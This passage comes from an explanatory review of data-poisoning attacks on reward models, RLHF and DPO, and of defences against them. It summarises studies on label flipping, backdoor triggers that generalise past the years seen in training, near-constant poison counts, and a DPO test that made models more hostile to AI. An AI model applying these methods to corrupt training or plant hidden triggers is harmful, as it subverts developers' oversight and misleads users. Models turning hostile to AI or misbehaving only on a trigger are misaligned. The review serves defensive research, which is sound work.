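The safety result is the most striking, since 0.3% of the 30,000-entry dataset is about 90 labels, and demotion worked equally well. However, it comes from a single run because training took so much computation, while the other figures are averages of five runs. It also depends heavily on the dataset, which covers a limited set of prompts and responses and contains many identical answers. As in the example with 100 comparisons, an attacker can reverse most of the evidence against a target by flipping the comparisons that it and its copies lost. A dataset with more varied answers would probably take more flips to poison.

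Wu and colleagues then trained a chatbot on the poisoned reward model, this time with a randomly chosen target answer. Without an attack, the chatbot picked that answer less than 1% of the time. With 1%, 3% and 5% of labels flipped, it did so 93%, 93.5% and 99% of the time. RankPoison had failed with 1% of labels flipped, but it was designed to change a model's behavior across all prompts, a much broader goal than changing one answer to one prompt.

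The robot experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with only 1,250 comparisons for each robot. Poisoning 1% of the labels, or about 12, demoted a movement of the Hopper robot nearly every time. These labels don't reflect human taste, because the researchers marked the movement with the higher simulator reward as the winner. They derived the Amazon comparisons from star ratings. The experiments cover several kinds of learning problem, but only the safety data record choices between two answers.

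The attacker needed less knowledge than the main experiments assumed. On the robots, gradient attacks computed on a different network worked about as well as those computed on the real one. Success fell slowly as the attacker saw less of the data. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary test comparisons hardly changed, so their owners would have had little warning.

### Why simple heuristics do so well

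For a linear reward model, the implicit gradient explains why a crude search for similar outcomes works. Flipping one comparison raises the target's lead over the average outcome by roughly

(c − x̄)ᵀ H⁻¹ (loser − winner)

where each term in brackets is a difference between lists of features, x̄ is the average outcome and H is the Hessian. The product is large when the loser resembles the target and the winner doesn't. Rank-by-distance checks the first condition and ignores the second, along with the Hessian. It is a rough version of the same calculation.

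The exact calculation isn't available for neural networks. On Atari images and Amazon text, Wu and colleagues had to compress the data to 20 numbers per outcome before computing gradients, then round the result so that each label was either flipped or left alone. A standard method that avoids computing the full Hessian took about 12 hours for a single Atari attack. After these approximations, the gradient method often had no advantage over the simpler attack, which an annotator could carry out just by judging which answers look alike.

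The paper does not explain why the linear model on Amazon ratings took twice as many flips as the neural network. It is probably because a linear model uses a single set of weights for all products. To raise the worst product to the top, the attacker has to change those weights so that they contradict most of the honest comparisons. A neural network can raise its scores for the target and similar products while barely changing the rest. The network fitted its training data perfectly, compared with 92.3% for the linear model, which suggests it was flexible enough to make such exceptions. Its accuracy on new comparisons was only slightly better, at 92.3% compared with 91.5%.

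### Doing the same damage with fewer flips

Neither paper established how few flips an attack requires. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, worked out bounds for reward models that multiply fixed features of an answer by learned weights. For comparison i, let φᵢ be the difference between the two answers' features, qᵢ the share of annotators who prefer the first, and pᵢ the share that the model predicts. Training ends when

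Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)φᵢ = 0

The labels affect the reward model only through the sum Σqᵢφᵢ, so sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. When there are many more comparisons than features, many sets have the same sum, and the attacker can look for the one with the fewest flips. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

Kusaka and colleagues started from RankPoison with 5% of labels flipped and tested the method on models with up to 13 billion parameters. It needed 8–13% fewer flips on a dataset of 74,000 comparisons and 20–30% fewer on one of 161,000. Flipping fewer labels sometimes weakened the attack. On the smallest model and the larger dataset, with 30% fewer flips, answers became 27% longer instead of 55%.

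They also proved that adding fixed features never makes an attack easier. This is compatible with the Amazon result because a neural network learns its features during training, which can make attacks much easier in their worst-case analysis.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Researchers disagree about whether DPO makes poisoning easier.

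Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, think that it is. They planted a backdoor that made models with about 7 billion parameters give harmful answers, by adding a trigger to some prompts and flipping the preference labels. To choose which comparisons to poison, they trained a clean model and picked those on which it most strongly favoured the preferred answer. After five passes through the data, poisoning 0.5% of it (about 212 comparisons) gave Llama 2 a harmfulness rating of 3.42 out of 5. Random selection needed 4% to reach 3.43, and earlier work on RLHF had also needed about 4%. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poisoned data, and even carefully chosen flips had to cover 25% of the data to match random flips on 50%.

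In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical analysis more favourable to DPO. Their attacker adds invented comparisons until the chatbot behaves almost exactly like a target model. With no honest data present, the number of invented comparisons needed to attack DPO grows with the square of the distance between the parameters of the target and the starting model. The further away the target, the better DPO resists the attack relative to RLHF, because DPO tends to keep the model closer to its starting point. The proof assumes simple models and an attacker who can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. The lower bound for DPO also falls by the number of honest comparisons, so it guarantees nothing when the honest dataset is large.

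One attacker flips labels and the other invents data, so these results don't directly conflict. Pathmanathan and colleagues also took their RLHF figure from earlier work rather than testing both training methods themselves. They found that DPO became easier to poison when they relaxed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which fits the theory of Nika and colleagues.

### Larger models

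Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to test models above 13 billion parameters and called for experiments on models of 30 or 65 billion. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. Their attacker can rewrite answers and add a trigger to prompts as well as change labels. In one attack, the attacker poisoned 3% of the comparisons to reward the chatbot for mentioning a name such as Tesla or Trump after the question "What do you think?"

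Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Across four such topics, the attack raised mentions by an average of 8 percentage points on the smallest Qwen-2.5 model, 78 on the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 on the 32-billion-parameter model. Both Yi-1.5 models tested resisted the attack almost completely. In a second attack, which made answers worse whenever the trigger appeared, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model had the largest average drop in quality of all 22 models tested.

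Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of times a model mentions a target entity rises linearly with the share of poisoned data. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla about fourfold, but 0.1% raises them by only about 15%, from a base well under one in a thousand. They concluded that even minimal poisoning can change a model substantially, but these figures suggest that a large change takes a few percent.

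In another experiment, they poisoned models to be unhelpful when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and included unpoisoned examples for 2022 and 2023. The models were also unhelpful for 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in training. Anyone testing a model before release would therefore miss some working triggers if they looked only for the exact triggers in the training data.

The percentage of training data that is poisoned may be the wrong measure for some attacks. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors planted in pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from a vast collection of text, using models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens.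 Attacks required nearly the same number of poisoned documents throughout, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows.

They didn't test reward models, but the Bradley–Terry example suggests the same conclusion for attacks on a single outcome. Adding comparisons of unrelated answers would lower the attacker's percentage of the data without adding much unpoisoned evidence about the target.

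*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the comparisons used for DPO favoured answers hostile to AI when the prompt was about AI. Both models tested expressed this hostility more often on new prompts, but less often than expected from the preference they had learned for hostile answers in the training pairs.

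## Defences from 2016 to 2026

Li and colleagues suggested two defences in their 2016 paper on recommenders, but tested neither. One was to watch for changes in the correlations between ratings, because profiles optimized for an attack may not show the patterns found among real users. This looks promising against the paper's own attacks, since even the more realistic fake profiles are generated without accounting for correlations between people's ratings of different films. The other was bagging, which trains several models on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. It seems less likely to help, because a random sample contains, on average, the same share of fake users as the full dataset.

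### Robust regression

In 2016, Vorobeychik and Li worked with Chang Liu of the University of Maryland and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University on a defence for linear regression. They tested it on synthetic data in *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016) and added a real dataset in a 2017 workshop paper, *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*.

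Their attacker sees the n clean training points, knows the training algorithm and its settings, and adds n₁ points with any features and answers. The defender sees only the combined data and doesn't know how the attacker chose the points, but must know a lower bound on n. The corruption ratio γ is n₁/n, so γ = 0.25 means one in five of the combined points is malicious.

Earlier robust methods assumed the features were independent and followed a particular kind of distribution. Liu and colleagues assume instead that the table of clean features is close to low-rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for nearly all of it. In housing data, for example, floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms tend to rise together. If there are k patterns, the clean rows lie in or near a k-dimensional subspace, such as a plane when k is 2.

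The first step is to find that subspace. Without noise, the method searches for n rows that fit in k dimensions. Suppose 100 clean rows lie in a plane, and 70 of them lie on one line. An attacker can choose a different plane through that line and add 30 rows to it. Each plane then contains 100 rows, and the defender cannot tell from the data which is real. If the attacker can add only 29, the false plane contains 99 rows and the search rejects it. In general, the defender can recover the subspace only if n₁ plus the largest number of clean rows that fit in k − 1 dimensions is less than n.

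When the data are noisy, the clean rows lie near the true subspace but not exactly on it. The defender can still find the true subspace if the clean rows are closer to it than any n − n₁ of them are to a false subspace. Liu and colleagues prove that otherwise there is an attack against which no algorithm succeeds more than half the time.

The second step, trimmed principal component regression, is needed because the attacker can put points inside the subspace and give them false answers. It describes each row by its k coordinates in the subspace, then fits a linear regression to the n points with the smallest squared errors and leaves out the rest.

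Trimming means training a model while leaving out the data points it fits worst. For example, the mean of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10 is 2.8. The 10 is 7.2 away from that mean and the other values are 1.8 away, so trimming one value removes the 10 and the mean becomes 1.

Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so the practical version starts with n random points, fits the model, keeps the n points that fit best, and repeats until the selection stops changing. It can stop at a poor solution. For example, if the values are 1, 1, 1, 10 and 10, the algorithm might start with one 1 and both 10s. Their mean is 7, which is 3 away from each 10 and 6 away from each 1, so the algorithm keeps the same three values and stops. Liu and colleagues report that random starts usually gave nearly optimal solutions.

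### The error bound

For any h > 1, they bound the average squared difference between the trimmed model's predictions and the true model's by

4σ²(1 + √(1/(1 − γ)))² log h

with probability at least 1 − c/h². Here c is a constant and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the clean answers. (Both versions of the paper print log c, but the 2016 proof derives log h.) The result assumes that the defender has recovered the subspace and found the best trimmed solution, that the noise is Gaussian with mean zero, that γ is below 1, and that n grows without limit.

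With γ = 0.25 and h = 10, the bound is about 43σ². It is loose, since it allows an error of 37σ² even without poison, when ordinary regression on unlimited data would have no error. The bound is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on how extreme the attacker's points are. If the clean answers contain no noise, the attacker can't shift the model at all.

However, the proof has a gap. It bounds the average error on the clean points that remain after trimming, then uses the law of large numbers to extend the result to new points. That law applies to random samples, but the remaining points are not a random sample because trimming keeps the points that fit best.

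### How well trimming worked

On noiseless synthetic tables with 400 rows and ten underlying patterns, Liu and colleagues' method identified every malicious row when there were 190 or fewer. Outlier pursuit, an earlier method, began to fail at 20. With noise added, the new method recovered the clean table when fewer than 120 rows were malicious. In a separate test of the regression step, with 20 features and up to half the points malicious, trimmed regression predicted almost as well as ordinary regression trained only on the clean points.

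The real dataset described 18,000 web domains that computers at a large company had contacted in 2015. The model estimated how likely each domain was to be malicious from 91 features, such as its age and the number of connections to it. The accuracy of ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights, fell sharply after 4,000 poisoned points. Trimmed regression stayed almost perfectly accurate until there were more than 10,000. The paper describes this as 55% of the data, which would make poisoned points the majority, a case the bound doesn't cover. If the researchers added the 10,000 points to 18,000 clean ones, the share was 36%.

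Liu, Li and Oprea then developed a simpler defence called TRIM with another team, without Vorobeychik (Jagielski et al., 2018, *Manipulating Machine Learning*). They kept the trimming but dropped the search for a subspace, because they thought real data usually don't meet the low-rank assumption. TRIM also works with regularized models such as ridge regression and LASSO.

The tests of the TRIM defence used data on house prices, loan interest rates and doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The strongest attack chose both the features and the target values of the added points. When poisoned points made up 20% of the training data, it changed the median patient's predicted warfarin dose by 139% under LASSO regression. With TRIM, the mean squared error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's on all three datasets, except in one case where it was 6% lower.

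Older robust methods did much worse because the attack produced points that resembled ordinary data. On house-price data, the attack multiplied ridge regression's error by 60. Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors, had about three times as much error as using no defence.

The results are impressive, but to use TRIM, the defender must know how many points the attacker added. The tests of both trimming methods also used attacks designed against ordinary regression, although Liu and colleagues' threat model allows the attacker to know the defence. An attacker who took trimming into account might do more damage.

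Jagielski and colleagues also prove a guarantee for part of the clean data. If the attacker adds αn points to n clean ones, the best trimmed model fits at least (1 − α)n of the clean points with a mean squared error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the unpoisoned model's training loss. For α = 0.2, that factor is 1.25, but the model could still be badly wrong about the remaining fifth of the clean points.

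### Why preferences are harder to protect

Even a guarantee on mean squared error over all the clean data would not protect a single target chosen by the attacker. A model that predicts 9,999 products exactly and misses one by 10 points has a mean squared error of only 0.01. Jagielski and colleagues tested availability attacks and left integrity attacks to future work.

Preference data also lack the outliers that trimming relies on. Suppose 100 honest people compare two answers, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. An attacker who flips 15 of the votes for A reverses the majority, to 45 for A and 55 for B. None of the flipped votes looks unusual, because 40 honest people also chose B. A vote can only be for A or B, so it can't stand out the way the 10 did in the earlier list of numbers.

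Trimming would make this attack more effective. A model trained on the flipped votes gives B a 55% chance of winning, so the votes it fits worst are the 45 for A, which are all honest. Dropping 15 of those raises B's share to 65%. Even without an attacker, trimming does harm because it discards honest minority opinions. Dropping 15 of the original votes for B would raise A's share from 60% to 71%.

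A reward model also learns from comparisons of similar answers, which could reveal a flipped label if the attacker did not flip their labels too. The rank-by-distance attack removes much of this evidence by flipping the most similar comparisons together.

Wu and colleagues argue that even if poisoning lowers a reward model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, the model's owner might not be suspicious, because honest disagreement among annotators could also explain the drop.

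### Tests on poisoned preferences

Wang and colleagues tried a simple version of trimming against RankPoison, their attack that makes a chatbot's answers longer. They removed the 5% of training examples with the highest loss and retrained.

| | No attack | RankPoison | RankPoison with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 63.1 | 85.6 | 76.8 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 73.1% | 65.3% |
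| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

Filtering removed about 40% of the extra length but made the chatbot more harmful than the attack alone had. The reward model's accuracy on safety returned to its original level, so a developer who checked only this accuracy would have thought the defence had worked.

RankPoison flips comparisons that a clean reward model scores almost equally, so the flipped labels don't have especially high losses. The filter probably removed many honest labels instead, including some from which the model had learned about unusual kinds of harm.

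Wu and colleagues tested four defences that other researchers had developed for classification:

- Spectral outlier removal looks for the direction in which the data vary most and removes the points that lie furthest along it.
- Loss-based removal trains a model, drops the points with the highest loss, and retrains. The researchers dropped 1.5 times as many points as the attacker had flipped, which assumes that the defender knows the attack budget.
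- Meta-Sift trains repeatedly to find a subset of the data that is likely to be clean.
- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels, which limits the influence of any one of them, and then uses Bayesian statistics to correct for the noise.

None of the four was consistently effective. The table gives the results for the three that the researchers ran on every kind of data.

| Data | Spectral removal | Loss-based removal | ALIBI |
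|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped on Hopper and Walker, but not Reacher |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Usually close to ALIBI | Most effective, but limited |
| Amazon ratings, 10% of labels flipped | Little effect | Little effect | Cut attack success from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |
| Safety of chatbot answers, 0.3% flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

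The researchers left Meta-Sift out of the safety test because it would have taken too much computation. The other three defences failed even though the attacker had flipped only about 90 labels and loss-based removal could discard about 135. They probably failed because the dataset contains many identical answers. Once the attacker has flipped most of the comparisons involving the target and its copies, the flipped labels agree with one another and the unflipped ones look like errors.

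### Collecting and using the data differently

Wu and colleagues suggest two precautions that they did not test. Developers could recruit many annotators and give each a small share of the work, so that a handful of malicious ones would control few labels. They could also ask several people about each comparison and record the majority's choice.

Voting would help if malicious annotators were few and received their comparisons at random. Suppose they make up 6% of annotators and always vote for the wrong answer, while honest annotators all agree. Going from one vote per comparison to five would cut the share of wrong labels from 6% to about 0.2%, because the attackers would need at least three of the five votes.

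Voting helps much less when honest people disagree. If they split 60 to 40, a majority of five picks the less popular answer 32% of the time without attackers and 38% with them. When each question gets a single vote, attackers raise that share only from 40% to about 44%, so voting increases their effect on close questions, the kind that RankPoison targets.

Another approach is to change which models train on the data. Developers often fine-tune the language model on the preferred answers in a preference dataset, then train the reward model on the comparisons. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) attacked both stages by adding invented comparisons meant to make the language model praise or criticize a target such as Coca Cola or Pfizer.

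In one test, researchers added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to a dataset of 44,000. The poisoned reward models scored answers that mentioned the target positively above the answers people had originally chosen 95% of the time, up from 31% for the clean model. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%. The researchers had used a language model to write answers that closely resembled the originals, and they concluded that detection was ineffective.

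Baumgärtner and colleagues found that training the language model and the reward model on separate data can weaken the attack. Their reinforcement learning method samples 32 answers to each prompt, picks the one the reward model scores highest, and trains the language model on it. A poisoned reward model can promote praise for Coca Cola only if some of the sampled answers contain it. If the language model writes such praise in 5% of its answers, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 32 will contain it. If it does so in 0.1%, the chance falls to 3%.

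Using separate datasets for fine-tuning and for the reward model helps less when the behaviour the attacker wants is already common. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their chatbot on a different dataset before using the poisoned reward model, and RankPoison still worked, presumably because it aims for long answers, which any chatbot sometimes gives. Developers who use DPO can't separate the data, because DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

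Adding more clean data can also fail as a defence. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changes as the clean dataset grows. Clean data might even help an attacker, because examples of normal behaviour without the trigger could teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger appears. When Fu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made their models unhelpful in 2024 and 2025, they included examples of normal behaviour for 2022 and 2023.
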